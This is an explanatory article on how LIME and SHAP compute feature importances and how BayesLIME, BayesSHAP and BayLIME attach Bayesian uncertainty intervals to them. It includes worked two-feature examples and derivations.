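# Uncertainty intervals for LIME and SHAP feature importances

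## What do LIME and SHAP compute, and why can two runs disagree?

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a number, called its importance. The number is positive if the feature raised the model's output and negative if it lowered it. For example, when a bank's model turns down a loan application, the applicant or an auditor may want to know how much income, age or existing debt affected the result. Both methods can treat the model as a black box, using only its inputs and outputs. They usually run the model on a random sample of inputs, so the importances are estimates, and a second run on the same prediction can produce different ones. The standard methods report no margin of error, but since 2020 several research groups have proposed ways to add an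 uncertainty interval, which is a range around each importance.

### How LIME builds an explanation

LIME is the older of the two methods. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) illustrate it in *Why Should I Trust You?* with a model that predicts that a patient has flu. LIME's explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

LIME first represents the input as a row of ones, one for each feature that a person could recognise, such as a word in a text or a patch of similar pixels in an image. It then makes perturbations, which are altered copies of the input in which some of the ones have become zeros. A zero means that the word has been removed or the patch has been made grey. For tables of numbers, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) explains that the default software divides each column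 into four ranges, and a one means that the perturbed value is in the same range as the original. The black box returns an output for each perturbation, typically the probability of some class.

Each perturbation then receives a kernel weight, which is large if the perturbation resembles the original input and small if it does not. Finally LIME fits a surrogate, a simple linear model that predicts the black box's outputs from the zeros and ones. The fit minimises the weighted squared error

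$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\Big(f(z)-\phi_0-\sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i z_i\Big)^2,\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big).$$

Here $f(z)$ is the black box's output for perturbation $z$, $z_i$ is 1 if the perturbation keeps feature $i$, $D$ is a distance from the original input $x$, and $\sigma$ is the kernel width, which sets how quickly the weights fall with distance. The coefficients $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_d$ are the importances. Ribeiro and colleagues' full objective also includes a penalty $\Omega$ on complicated surrogates. In practice, the penalty caps the number of features shown, and LIME picks those features with the lasso, a regression that sets weak coefficients to exactly zero.

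Leaving feature selection aside, the fit has a closed-form solution, which Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) write in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* as $\hat\phi=(Z^\top WZ+I)^{-1}Z^\top Wy$, where the rows of $Z$ are the perturbations, $W$ holds the kernel weights on its diagonal and $y$ lists the black box's outputs. The identity matrix $I$ pulls the coefficients slightly towards zero, with less effect as the number of perturbations grows. All the randomness in $\hat\phi$ comes from the random choice of perturbations.

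### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

SHAP starts from a problem in cooperative game theory, how to divide a payoff fairly among players who earned it together. The players are now the features. A coalition $S$ is the set of features that a perturbation keeps, and $v(S)$ is the black box's output when only those features are present, in practice an average over plausible values for the absent ones. The Shapley value of a feature is its average contribution over all the orders in which the features could join:

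$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{d!}\sum_{R}\Big[v\big(B_R(i)\cup\{i\}\big)-v\big(B_R(i)\big)\Big],$$

where $R$ runs over the $d!$ possible orders of the $d$ features and $B_R(i)$ is the coalition of features that come before feature $i$ in order $R$. The appeal of this formula is a uniqueness result. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, drew on earlier game theory to show that only Shapley values satisfy certain reasonable demands on an additive explanation. The importances must add up to the gap between the prediction and the baseline output, a missing feature must get zero, and a feature's importance must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

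For example, suppose a model with two features has outputs $v(\text{none})=0$, $v(1)=0.4$, $v(2)=0.2$ and $v(\text{both})=0.8$. If feature 1 joins first, it adds 0.4 and feature 2 then adds another 0.4. If feature 2 joins first, it adds 0.2 and feature 1 then adds 0.6. Averaging over the two orders gives feature 1 a Shapley value of 0.5 and feature 2 a value of 0.3, which sum to $v(\text{both})-v(\text{none})=0.8$, as required.

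With two features this takes four black-box outputs. With twenty it takes more than a million, since each extra feature doubles the number of coalitions. Lundberg and Lee's way round this is KernelSHAP, which rests on a surprising fact: a weighted linear regression of the same form as LIME's has the Shapley values as its coefficients, provided that the kernel weight of a coalition is

$$\mu(S)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}.$$

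The weight is infinite for the empty coalition and the full one, which forces the surrogate to match the black box exactly on both. Among the other coalitions, the formula gives more weight to those that are nearly empty or nearly full. With ten features, a coalition of one or nine has 70 times the weight of a coalition of five. Lundberg and Lee's intuition for why a kernel like this should exist is that the Shapley formula is a difference between averages, and an average is the solution of a least-squares problem.

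In the two-feature model, the constraints fix the intercept at 0 and require $\phi_1+\phi_2=0.8$. The two single-feature coalitions have equal weight, so the regression minimises $(\phi_1-0.4)^2+(\phi_2-0.2)^2$. The solution is again $\phi_1=0.5$ and $\phi_2=0.3$.

LIME's kernel gives different importances. If each of the four coalitions enters the fit once, the kernel cuts the weight to a quarter for each feature removed, and no penalty shrinks the coefficients towards zero, the least-squares importances are 0.56 and 0.36.

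| Features kept | Black box | KernelSHAP surrogate | LIME surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | −0.128 |
| 1 only | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.432 |
| 2 only | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.232 |
| both | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.792 |

Neither surrogate reproduces the black box, because the two features together add 0.2 more than the sum of what they add alone, and a linear model has no term for this interaction. The kernel determines how the extra 0.2 is spread across the terms the model does have. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports the same effect in larger models, where the Shapley kernel and LIME's exponential kernel assign non-linear effects to features differently.

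### Where the randomness enters

KernelSHAP's regression returns exact Shapley values when it includes every coalition, as *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) explains, but it normally includes only a sample of them. Covert and Lee (2020) point out in *Improving KernelSHAP* that KernelSHAP then gives no uncertainty estimate and no guidance on how many samples are enough.

Sampling is unnecessary with two features, but this small case shows how sampling alone can make runs disagree. Each draw picks coalition {1} or {2} with equal probability, and the black box returns the same output for a given coalition in every run. The constrained regression then estimates $\phi_1$ as $0.4+0.2s$, where $s$ is the share of draws that picked {2}. A run of four draws that splits three to one in favour of {1} gives importances of 0.45 and 0.35, while the opposite split gives 0.55 and 0.25. Only an even split,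 which has probability 3/8, gives the exact values.

With more draws, $s$ tends towards one half and the estimate towards 0.5. LIME's coefficients also settle as the number of perturbations grows. For text, Mardaoui and Garreau (2020) proved in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* that they concentrate around a fixed vector that depends only on the model, the document and LIME's settings. An interval around an importance should contain this limit, which we call the target value. For KernelSHAP, the target value is the exact Shapley value, and for LIME it is the coefficient after unlimited perturbations.

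Slack and colleagues explained one record from COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants used to predict reoffending, first with 100 perturbations and then with 2,000, and the two sets of importances contradicted each other. At 100 perturbations, the intervals they computed overlapped so much that no feature clearly led, but at 2,000 the feature "Female" did. Ribeiro and colleagues had earlier been more optimistic, describing LIME as "fairly robust to sampling noise" because distant perturbations get little weight.

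That comparison changes the number of perturbations, but Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020) kept it at 100 in *BayLIME*. They ran LIME three times on one photograph that an image classifier had labelled "Bernese mountain dog" and got three visibly different sets of important patches. LIME's default for text is much higher, at 5,000, but running time grows in proportion to the number of perturbations, and their system could process roughly 100 in 20 seconds.

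Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, ran LIME 100 times on one case from a breast-cancer dataset, with 1,000 perturbations per run, and recorded the top five features. Only three features appeared consistently, and even their order changed. They attributed this partly to the lasso step, which can turn a small sampling fluctuation into a different choice of feature. That case is a single input picked to illustrate the problem. Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, made the broadest measurements, explaining 50 inputs from each of six datasets with 500 queries per explanation. They compared the top-five lists from repeated runs by dividing the number of shared features by the number appearing in either list. LIME averaged between 0.65 and 0.77. Two lists that share four of their five features score 0.67, so a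 typical pair of runs disagreed about roughly one feature in five.

Still, some explanations are stable. In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) trained a model to imitate the COMPAS risk scores, ran LIME on it 50 times for each of two COMPAS records, and found nearly the same features every time. A user with a single run cannot tell whether the explanation is stable, which is the practical argument for an interval.

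### Four sources of doubt

Redrawing the perturbations is one of the things that can change a feature's importance. The uncertainty this causes is called sampling uncertainty, and using more perturbations reduces it. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) measured it on 250 inputs from a census dataset, with the model held fixed. Drawing again from the same pool of 150 similar records changed the top-ranked feature in 8% of cases.

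Misfit, the gap between the linear surrogate and the black box, does not shrink. Ribeiro and colleagues warned that a model that is strongly non-linear near the input may have no faithful linear explanation, and *Explaining the Explainer (2020)*, an earlier analysis of LIME for tabular data, proves that the surrogate's local error generally stays above zero. The error can also be larger near the explained input, where accuracy matters most. In a synthetic test with inputs near a decision boundary, Burger found a mean squared gap of 0.109 close to the explained input, against 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood, because most perturbations lay further out and dominated the fit.

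Misfit and sampling uncertainty are closely connected. If we change the two-feature model so that $v(\text{both})=0.6$, the features simply add, so the surrogate fits perfectly and KernelSHAP returns 0.4 and 0.2 whichever coalitions it draws. When a black box always gives the same output for the same input, and each run has enough perturbations to determine the fit, runs disagree only because the surrogate is wrong somewhere and the draw determines which errors enter the fit. (LIME's regression also pulls the coefficients slightly towards zero, which adds a little variation.) A method can therefore use the surrogate's errors to estimate sampling uncertainty.

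The explainer's settings are a further source of doubt because changing them changes the target value itself. Even without any sampling, LIME's importances in the two-feature model would be close to 0.6 and 0.4 with a very narrow kernel, and close to 0.5 and 0.3 with a very wide one. Mardaoui and Garreau show a real case in which the word "came" has a negative importance at one kernel width and a positive one at the default. They know of no principled way to choose the width. For tabular data, Garreau and von Luxburg found that some widths reduce a feature's importance to zero.

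The way perturbations are generated also affects LIME's importances. When Burger shuffled columns of the sampled records, breaking the links between features, the top feature changed in 16% to 20% of cases. LIME's own generator changed it in 90%, though that generator differed in several respects at once. The shuffled and unshuffled surrogates predicted the black box about equally well on fresh records, so their accuracy gave no reason to prefer either set of importances. SHAP requires a similar choice about how to represent an "absent" feature. One option uses reference values regardless of the features kept, and another uses values that are likely given those features. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two definitions give the same Shapley values only when the features are independent.

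The last source of disagreement is the trained model and its data. A developer who retrains on a different sample of customers gets a different black box, perhaps equally accurate, with different importances for the same applicant. *$\phi$-Table* (2025) lists the fitted predictor among the sources of variation in attributions, alongside perturbation draws and background samples. Someone using the importances to learn what predicts default in general has to consider the other models that the data could have produced, whereas someone auditing the model that refused the loan only needs to know about that model.

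No single interval method covers all these sources of uncertainty. The Bayesian intervals of Slack and colleagues describe sampling uncertainty, and a separate quantity in their model describes misfit. As the number of perturbations increases, the intervals shrink toward zero width, but the misfit remains. Covert and Lee's intervals describe only sampling uncertainty. Both approaches treat the settings and the trained model as fixed, although other methods let the trained model vary.

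### What an interval means

This literature uses two kinds of interval. A credible interval is a range that contains the target value with a stated probability, given a statistical model and a prior (a description of what was believed before seeing the data). Slack and colleagues' credible intervals support statements such as "there is a 95% chance that the feature importance lies within this range", which are only as reliable as the model behind them. A confidence interval is a range produced by a procedure that captures the target value in a stated share of many repeated runs, such as 95%. That share is not the probability that any single range contains the value.

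Coverage is the share of intervals that contain their target. For the two-feature model, we could measure it by running the explainer a thousand times and counting how many intervals for feature 1 include 0.5. If about 950 of the 95% intervals do, they are calibrated. The same test applies to credible intervals, which can fail it badly, as *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) reports for BayesSHAP, the Bayesian version of KernelSHAP.

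The check requires knowing the target's value, which for Shapley values means querying the model on every coalition. With eight features that takes only 256 queries, so a user could compute the exact values and skip the interval. The check also requires specifying which target the interval should cover. For feature 1, an interval from 0.54 to 0.58 contains LIME's limit of 0.56 under the kernel used above but not the Shapley value of 0.5.

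## How do BayesLIME and BayesSHAP put an interval on each importance?

BayesLIME fits LIME's linear surrogate with Bayesian regression, which gives each importance a probability distribution instead of a single number. The distribution is centred on the coefficient from LIME's closed-form fit, and its middle 95% is the credible interval. BayesSHAP does the same for KernelSHAP. Slack and colleagues derive both methods from one statistical model and change only the kernel weights. They posted the work in 2020 and presented it at the NeurIPS conference in 2021.

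### The statistical model

The model describes how the black box's output $y$ for a perturbation $z$ relates to the importances:

$$y=\phi^\top z+\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\mid\sigma^2\sim N\!\big(0,\ \sigma^2/\pi_x(z)\big),$$

$$\phi\mid\sigma^2\sim N(0,\ \sigma^2 I),\qquad \sigma^2\sim\text{Scaled-Inv-}\chi^2(n_0,\ \sigma_0^2).$$

The first line models the output as the surrogate's prediction plus a normally distributed error. Dividing the variance by the kernel weight $\pi_x(z)$ allows larger errors for distant perturbations, so they have less influence on the fit. The second line gives the priors, which describe the parameters before any queries. Each importance is centred on zero, with a spread tied to $\sigma$. The prior for $\sigma^2$ is a scaled inverse chi-squared distribution, which covers only positive numbers and acts as if the user had already seen $n_0$ observations with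 an average squared error of $\sigma_0^2$. Slack and colleagues advise setting $n_0$ and $\sigma_0^2$ close to zero, because users rarely know much in advance about how the black box behaves around one input.

If the black box's outputs are repeatable, the error term $\varepsilon$ is the misfit at $z$, not noise in the usual sense. Because the perturbations are drawn at random, the misfit looks like noise, and the Bayesian model treats it as independent normal draws.

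Dividing by $\pi_x(z)$ therefore assumes that misfit is smallest near the explained input. LIME doesn't need this assumption, because its weights only express how much the user cares about each region. The assumption was wrong in Burger's test near a decision boundary. Chugh and colleagues still based their 2026 method for choosing perturbations on the same regression.

### From the model to the interval

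Multiplying the densities of the $N$ outputs by the two priors gives the joint posterior density of the importances and $\sigma^2$, up to a constant:

$$p(\phi,\sigma^2\mid Z,y)\ \propto\ (\sigma^2)^{-\frac{N+d+n_0}{2}-1}\exp\!\left(-\frac{(y-Z\phi)^\top W(y-Z\phi)+\phi^\top\phi+n_0\sigma_0^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The first term in the numerator is LIME's weighted squared error. The second, $\phi^\top\phi$, comes from the prior and penalises large importances. Completing the square combines these two terms into

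$$(\phi-\hat\phi)^\top V^{-1}(\phi-\hat\phi)+Ns^2,$$

where

$$V=(Z^\top WZ+I)^{-1},\qquad \hat\phi=VZ^\top Wy,\qquad s^2=\frac1N\Big[(y-Z\hat\phi)^\top W(y-Z\hat\phi)+\hat\phi^\top\hat\phi\Big].$$

We can check this by expanding both expressions. The quadratic terms agree because $V^{-1}=Z^\top WZ+I$, the linear terms agree because $V^{-1}\hat\phi=Z^\top Wy$, and $Ns^2$ is the value at $\phi=\hat\phi$.

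For a fixed $\sigma^2$, only the squared term depends on $\phi$, so the importances have a normal distribution, $N(\hat\phi,\sigma^2V)$. Integrating over $\phi$ produces a factor $(\sigma^2)^{d/2}$, which cancels the $d$ in the exponent. What remains is another scaled inverse chi-squared distribution:

$$\sigma^2\mid Z,y\ \sim\ \text{Scaled-Inv-}\chi^2\!\left(N+n_0,\ \frac{n_0\sigma_0^2+Ns^2}{N+n_0}\right).$$

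The last step averages the normal distribution of $\phi$ over this uncertainty about $\sigma^2$. The result is a Student's t distribution, which is bell-shaped like the normal but has heavier tails. With $n_0$ near zero, the distribution of a single importance is

$$\phi_i\mid Z,y\ \sim\ t_N\big(\hat\phi_i,\ V_{ii}s^2\big),$$

and the 95% credible interval is $\hat\phi_i\pm t_{N,0.975}\sqrt{V_{ii}s^2}$. The multiplier $t_{N,0.975}$ is 2.78 for four perturbations and 1.98 for a hundred, and it settles at 1.96. Anyone comparing formulas across papers should note that Chugh and colleagues leave the division by $N$ out of $s^2$.

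### The interval in the two-feature model

Suppose BayesLIME queries each of the four inputs of the two-feature model once (the outputs are 0, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.8), with every kernel weight equal to 1 and $n_0$ near zero. Then

$$Z^\top WZ+I=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix},\qquad V=\begin{pmatrix}0.375&-0.125\\-0.125&0.375\end{pmatrix},\qquad Z^\top Wy=\begin{pmatrix}1.2\\1.0\end{pmatrix},$$

and the posterior means are 0.325 and 0.225. The surrogate misses the four outputs by 0, 0.075, −0.025 and 0.25. The squares of these errors add up to 0.06875, and $\hat\phi^\top\hat\phi$ contributes another 0.15625, so $s^2=0.225/4=0.05625$. The interval for feature 1 is

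$$0.325\pm2.776\times\sqrt{0.375\times0.05625}=0.325\pm0.403,$$

which runs from −0.078 to 0.728. Feature 2 has the same half-width around 0.225.

A mean of 0.325 is low for a feature that adds 0.4 on its own and 0.6 when the other feature is present. Most of the shortfall comes from the identity matrix in $V$. Without it, the means would be 0.467 and 0.267. Including the identity matrix is equivalent to adding one made-up perturbation per feature, which keeps only that feature, has weight 1 and returns an output of 0. Here, that adds two made-up perturbations to the four real ones, which pulls both importances towards zero.

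The made-up records also widen the interval, because $\hat\phi^\top\hat\phi$, the surrogate's squared error on them, accounts for more than two-thirds of $s^2$. If we remove these records from both $V$ and $s^2$ and keep the same multiplier, the interval becomes 0.467 ± 0.131. Setting $n_0$ near zero does not weaken this pull, because $n_0$ is a parameter of the prior on $\sigma^2$, not the prior on the importances.

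The prior's pull weakens as the number of perturbations $N$ grows, at a rate that depends on the kernel weights. Suppose each perturbation keeps each feature with probability 1/2, and the average kernel weight is $\bar\pi$. If we ignore any link between the weights and the features kept, the prior multiplies the differences between importances by about $\bar\pi N/(\bar\pi N+4)$. With 100 perturbations, the differences shrink by about 4% when every weight is 1 and by about 29% when the average weight is 0.1.

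The remaining gap, from 0.467 to 0.5, arises because the equations have no intercept. *Source code for tint.attr.models.bayes_linear*, an independent implementation in time_interpret, a Python library for explaining time-series models, adds one. With an intercept but no identity matrix, the means are 0.5 and 0.3. By default, however, the code includes the identity matrix and extends it to the intercept, which gives means of 0.275 and 0.175.

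In this example, BayesLIME has queried every possible input, so no sampling uncertainty remains, and a user could compute the target value of 0.467 exactly. The interval is still 0.8 wide because the model treats the four outputs as noisy readings from an unlimited supply. This simplification is reasonable with twenty features and a few hundred perturbations, which cover a tiny part of the roughly one million coalitions, but it makes the interval too wide when there are only a handful of features.

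### Simulation and running time

Slack and colleagues obtain their intervals by sampling from the posterior, drawing first a value of $\sigma^2$ and then a set of importances given that value. Sampling is unnecessary for a single importance or the difference between two, because each has a t distribution. In the example, the difference has mean 0.1 and squared scale $(V_{11}+V_{22}-2V_{12})s^2=0.05625$, so the posterior probability that feature 1 has the larger importance is about 65%. Sampling is still the easy way to answer questions about many features at once, such as how likely a feature is to be among the top five.

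Simulating an interval adds sampling error. time_interpret takes as many posterior draws as there were perturbations, measures how far each draw lies from the posterior mean, and reports the 95th percentile of those distances as the half-width. With 100 perturbations, the simulation alone gives the half-width a standard error of roughly 10%. The formula avoids this error and takes less computation.

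Guo and colleagues (2018) built an earlier Bayesian explainer that needed simulation even to fit its surrogate, a mixture of regressions. They fitted it by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which samples from a distribution through a long chain of random steps. *EBLIME* (2023), a later Bayesian variant of LIME, describes the mixture as an approximation to the whole black box, not only to the area around one input.

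Slack and colleagues timed the MCMC method, BayesLIME and BayesSHAP on one ImageNet photograph and the image classifier VGG16. They restricted the MCMC method's mixture to a single component, which makes it similar to their own model. The MCMC method took 139.2 seconds, BayesLIME 20.3 and BayesSHAP 21.1. Most of the sevenfold difference presumably comes from using a formula instead of MCMC sampling, since the conditions were the same. The comparison covers only speed, and with one component the older method loses the flexibility of a mixture.

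### What happens as the number of perturbations grows

As the number of perturbations goes to infinity, the intervals shrink to zero width, the posterior means converge, and the variance of the error term converges to the surrogate's misfit (Proposition 3.2 of Slack and colleagues' paper). We can see all three in the two-feature model by repeating the same four queries.

| Perturbations | Mean for feature 1 | Half-width of 95% interval | $s^2$ |
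|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.325 | 0.403 | 0.0563 |
| 40 | 0.446 | 0.051 | 0.0103 |
| 400 | 0.464 | 0.010 | 0.0041 |
| 4,000 | 0.466 | 0.003 | 0.0034 |
| Limit | 0.467 | 0 | 0.0033 |

The width shrinks because $V$ does. If a coin toss decides whether each perturbation keeps a feature, Slack and colleagues' approximation for large $N$ is

$$V_{ii}\approx\frac{4}{\bar\pi N},$$

so halving an interval takes about four times as many perturbations. (The approximation fits a surrogate with an intercept. Without one, the value is smaller by a factor of $d/(d+1)$, which is a third less for two features and negligible for a hundred.) The same relation lets a user estimate in advance how many queries a chosen width will need.

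Slack and colleagues prove that the means converge by writing the outputs as $y=Z\phi^*+\varepsilon$, where $\phi^*$ is the true vector of importances, and letting the errors average out to zero. A deterministic black box needs a different justification, because the error at a given input is the same every time. In the two-feature model, the best surrogate without an intercept is 0.067 too low when both features are present, however often BayesLIME repeats the query. The means still converge if we define $\phi^*$ as the best weighted linear fit over all possible perturbations, because the errors of that fit are uncorrelated with the features under the kernel weights, which is enough for them to cancel. But the best linear fit may still be poor, so a narrow interval can surround a coefficient that describes the black box badly.

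Slack and colleagues illustrate the difference between hard and easy surfaces with two artificial functions, one linear and one curved. They ran LIME 1,000 times and BayesLIME once on each, with 25 and then with 250 perturbations. LIME's explanations varied most on the curved function with 25 perturbations, and BayesLIME's credible region was widest there too. The method is attractive mainly because one run gives an idea of how much a thousand runs would vary. The drawings cannot show whether the intervals are calibrated.

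### Error uncertainty

BayesLIME's second output describes the misfit. The steps that gave a t distribution for each importance also give one for the error term:

$$\varepsilon\mid Z,y\ \sim\ t_N(0,\ s^2),$$

again with $n_0$ near zero. In Slack (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations For ML*, a set of lecture slides, this is called error uncertainty, in contrast to the feature importance uncertainty that the credible intervals express.

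Slack and colleagues use the height of this density at zero as a quality score. A high score means that the surrogate's predictions tend to be close to the black box's outputs. For the two-feature model, the score is 1.58 after four perturbations and 6.84 after 4,000, and it approaches 6.91 as more are added. If we change the model so that the features add, with $v(\text{both})=0.6$, a linear surrogate can reproduce it perfectly and the score grows without limit. But after four perturbations the additive model scores only 1.97, because the penalty term $\hat\phi^\top\hat\phi$ still dominates $s^2$. At small sample sizes, the score is therefore a poor guide to whether a linear explanation suits the black box.

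The score also depends on the units of the output, so expressing probabilities as percentages divides it by 100. If the black box's output hardly changes across the perturbations, almost any surrogate will score well because there is little to predict.

The score also depends on the kernel, because $s^2$ sums the weighted squared errors but divides by the number of perturbations instead of the sum of the weights. Suppose the misfit is equally large everywhere and the average weight is 0.1. With many perturbations, $s^2$ will be a tenth of the actual mean squared misfit, and the score will be about three times what it would be if every weight were 1. Narrowing the kernel may therefore improve the score without improving the fit. The score is safest for comparing explanations that share an output scale and a kernel.

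The two kinds of uncertainty come together when BayesLIME predicts the output for a perturbation it has not tried. That prediction has the distribution

$$\hat y(z)\mid Z,y\ \sim\ t_N\big(\hat\phi^\top z,\ (1+z^\top Vz)\,s^2\big).$$

The term $z^\top Vz$ reflects uncertainty about the importances and shrinks with more queries, while the 1 represents misfit between the explanation and the model, which more queries don't reduce. Slack and colleagues also use the variance of this prediction to choose which perturbations to query next.

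### Changing the kernel gives BayesSHAP

Slack and colleagues get BayesSHAP by replacing LIME's exponential kernel with the Shapley kernel and changing nothing else. The derivation still holds because it doesn't depend on the formula for the weights. But it requires finite weights, and the Shapley kernel gives infinite weight to the empty and full coalitions.

There are several ways to deal with this in ordinary KernelSHAP. The explanation library Captum always includes both coalitions and gives each a weight of 1,000,000. A demonstration notebook from the SHAP project uses 10,000. SLDS LMU's lecture slides, *Interpretable Machine Learning*, leave the two coalitions out of the regression. The requirement that the importances add up must then be a separate constraint, because without it a regression on the two single-feature coalitions returns 0.4 and 0.2. The choice between 10,000 and 1,000,000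 hardly matters. In the two-feature model, an ordinary regression with either weight gives Shapley values correct to four decimal places.

In the Bayesian version, a large weight on the empty coalition can make the intervals too wide to be useful if the surrogate has no intercept. Such a surrogate always predicts 0 for the empty coalition. If the black box returns 0.1 there, no choice of importances can remove this error, and with four perturbations a weight of 1,000,000 adds 2,500 to $s^2$. Subtracting the baseline output first, or including an intercept, avoids the problem.

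The identity matrix has a larger effect on the importances. Sarpong and Commey point out that KernelSHAP's coefficients equal the Shapley values when the regression has no penalty, but the prior in BayesSHAP is a penalty. With Captum's weights and each of the four coalitions entered once, the equations above give importances of 0.45 and 0.35 for the two-feature model, each with a half-width of 0.41, while the exact Shapley values are 0.5 and 0.3. The heavy weight on the full coalition keeps the sum at 0.8, so the prior pulls the two importances towards each other instead of shrinking both.

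How much this matters in larger models depends on where the kernel enters the calculation. Suppose every coalition enters the regression once, with the weight from the Shapley formula, and the importances must add up exactly. The penalty then multiplies each importance's distance from the average importance by

$$\frac{d-1}{2d-1},$$

which is 9/19 for ten features. The differences between features would come out at less than half their true size, even after the black box had answered all 1,024 possible queries. Captum applies the kernel differently: it draws coalitions with probabilities proportional to the Shapley kernel and then gives each draw a weight of 1. The two approaches are equivalent for ordinary KernelSHAP, where multiplying every weight by a constant changes nothing. Under the Bayesian prior they are not. With ten features and only 100 draws of weight 1, the loss is about 5%.

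Removing the identity matrix from $V$ restores the Shapley values, but correcting the intervals also requires removing the penalty term $\hat\phi^\top\hat\phi$ from $s^2$. time_interpret's *Attribution Methods* lists Bayesian versions of both LIME and KernelSHAP, and the library's regression has a switch that removes the identity matrix but leaves the penalty term. For the two-feature model with Captum's weights, the resulting formula gives feature 1 an interval of 0.50 ± 0.59, whereas removing both gives 0.50 ± 0.14. The difference shrinks as the number of perturbations grows, and after 1,000 draws the leftover term adds only about 3% to $s^2$.

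## What do prior beliefs add to the explanation?

BayesLIME centres its prior on zero, so the user starts with no opinion about which features matter. Zhao and colleagues independently developed BayLIME, which they presented at the UAI conference in 2021. It lets the user choose another centre, such as the importances found for similar inputs. BayLIME is mainly meant to make explanations more consistent across repeated runs and less sensitive to the choice of kernel width, and it produces intervals as a by-product.

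### A weighted average of prior and data

BayLIME fits a linear surrogate with normally distributed errors, as BayesLIME does. The errors have precision $\alpha$ (one divided by the variance), scaled by the kernel weights. The prior for the importances is $N(\mu_0,\lambda^{-1}I)$, where $\mu_0$ lists the prior means and a larger $\lambda$ expresses more confidence in them. The posterior is normal, with mean and covariance

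$$\mu_n=V_n\big(\lambda\mu_0+\alpha Z^\top Wy\big),\qquad V_n=(\lambda I+\alpha Z^\top WZ)^{-1}.$$

Let $\hat\phi_{LS}=(Z^\top WZ)^{-1}Z^\top Wy$ be the estimate that LIME would give without its penalty. Then $Z^\top Wy=Z^\top WZ\,\hat\phi_{LS}$, and substituting this into the posterior mean gives

$$\mu_n=\lambda V_n\,\mu_0+\alpha V_nZ^\top WZ\,\hat\phi_{LS}.$$

The matrices in front of $\mu_0$ and $\hat\phi_{LS}$ add up to the identity, so the posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the LIME estimate. Setting $\mu_0=0$ and $\lambda=\alpha$ gives BayesLIME's posterior mean.

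With a single standardised feature and the same kernel weight $w$ for all $n$ perturbations, the formula becomes

$$\mu_n=\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\alpha wn}\,\mu_0+\frac{\alpha wn}{\lambda+\alpha wn}\,\hat\phi_{LS}.$$

If $\lambda=20$, $\alpha=1$, $w=1$ and $n=100$, the prior gets a weight of 20/120, or one sixth. A prior mean of 0.5 and a LIME estimate of 0.2 give a combined estimate of 0.25. For an on-off feature that is present in half the perturbations, the data term falls from 100 to 50, and the combined estimate is 0.286.

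Zhao and colleagues interpret $\lambda$ as the number of data points behind the prior. That works when $\alpha$ is close to 1, but $\alpha$ depends on the units of the output. If the black box returns probabilities and the surrogate is typically off by 0.1, $\alpha$ is about 100, and a hundred perturbations outweigh a prior with $\lambda=20$ by 500 to one. Expressing the same outputs as percentages lowers $\alpha$ to 0.01, and the prior then gets 95% of the weight unless the user also rescales $\lambda$. BayesLIME avoids this problem by tying the spread of its prior to $\sigma$.

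In the two-feature model, a sensible prior mean would be what each feature adds on its own, 0.4 and 0.2. With this prior, the same four queries as before and $\lambda=\alpha$, BayLIME returns importances of 0.45 and 0.25, compared with 0.325 and 0.225 from BayesLIME's zero-centred prior and 0.467 and 0.267 from least squares. A prior belief about one feature also affects the importance of the other. Raising the prior mean of feature 2 by 0.8 lowers the importance of feature 1 by 0.1, because both importances are fitted to the same outputs.

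### Where the prior comes from

BayLIME has three options, which differ in how much the user supplies.

| Option | Prior mean $\mu_0$ | Prior precision $\lambda$ | Error precision $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prior knowledge | zero | from the data | from the data |
| Partial prior | from the user | from the user | from the data |
| Full prior | from the user | from the user | from the user |

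The software estimates a precision from the data by choosing the value that makes the observed outputs most probable under the model. It then treats the estimate as exact, which tends to make BayLIME's posterior too narrow when there are few perturbations. BayesLIME instead averages over the possible values of $\sigma^2$.

Zhao and colleagues tried three sources of prior knowledge. For tabular data, they averaged LIME's importances over a group of similar inputs and set $\lambda$ to the size of the group. For images, they used Grad-CAM, a method that computes a heatmap from a neural network's gradients. They averaged the heatmap within each image patch and rescaled it to match the surrogate's coefficients. They derived $\lambda$ from the dimensions of the network's last convolutional layer, which gave values between 54.8 and 68.5 for three networks. The third source was NeuralCleanse, a tool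 that searches a network for hidden triggers, for which they set $\lambda$ to the number of classes. These rules for setting $\lambda$ are convenient, but none of them measures how accurate the prior is.

### Agreement between runs

To measure consistency, Zhao and colleagues explained house-price predictions 200 times each and compared the feature rankings using Kendall's W, which is 0 for no agreement and 1 for identical rankings. LIME's rankings showed very little agreement with fewer than about 200 perturbations, and BayLIME without prior knowledge was indistinguishable from LIME. Informative priors raised the agreement, and the ratio $\lambda/\alpha$ determined the size of the increase. Two full priors with a ratio of 20 gave practically the same agreement curve, while a ratio of 200 gave higher agreement.

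Part of this improvement is automatic, because the prior mean was the same in all 200 runs. With no perturbations, BayLIME would return the prior every time and get the maximum agreement score of 1. In some settings, agreement therefore fell at first as perturbations were added to a small sample, then rose again once the LIME estimate became stable. The prior also came from earlier LIME runs, whose queries aren't included in the number of perturbations compared.

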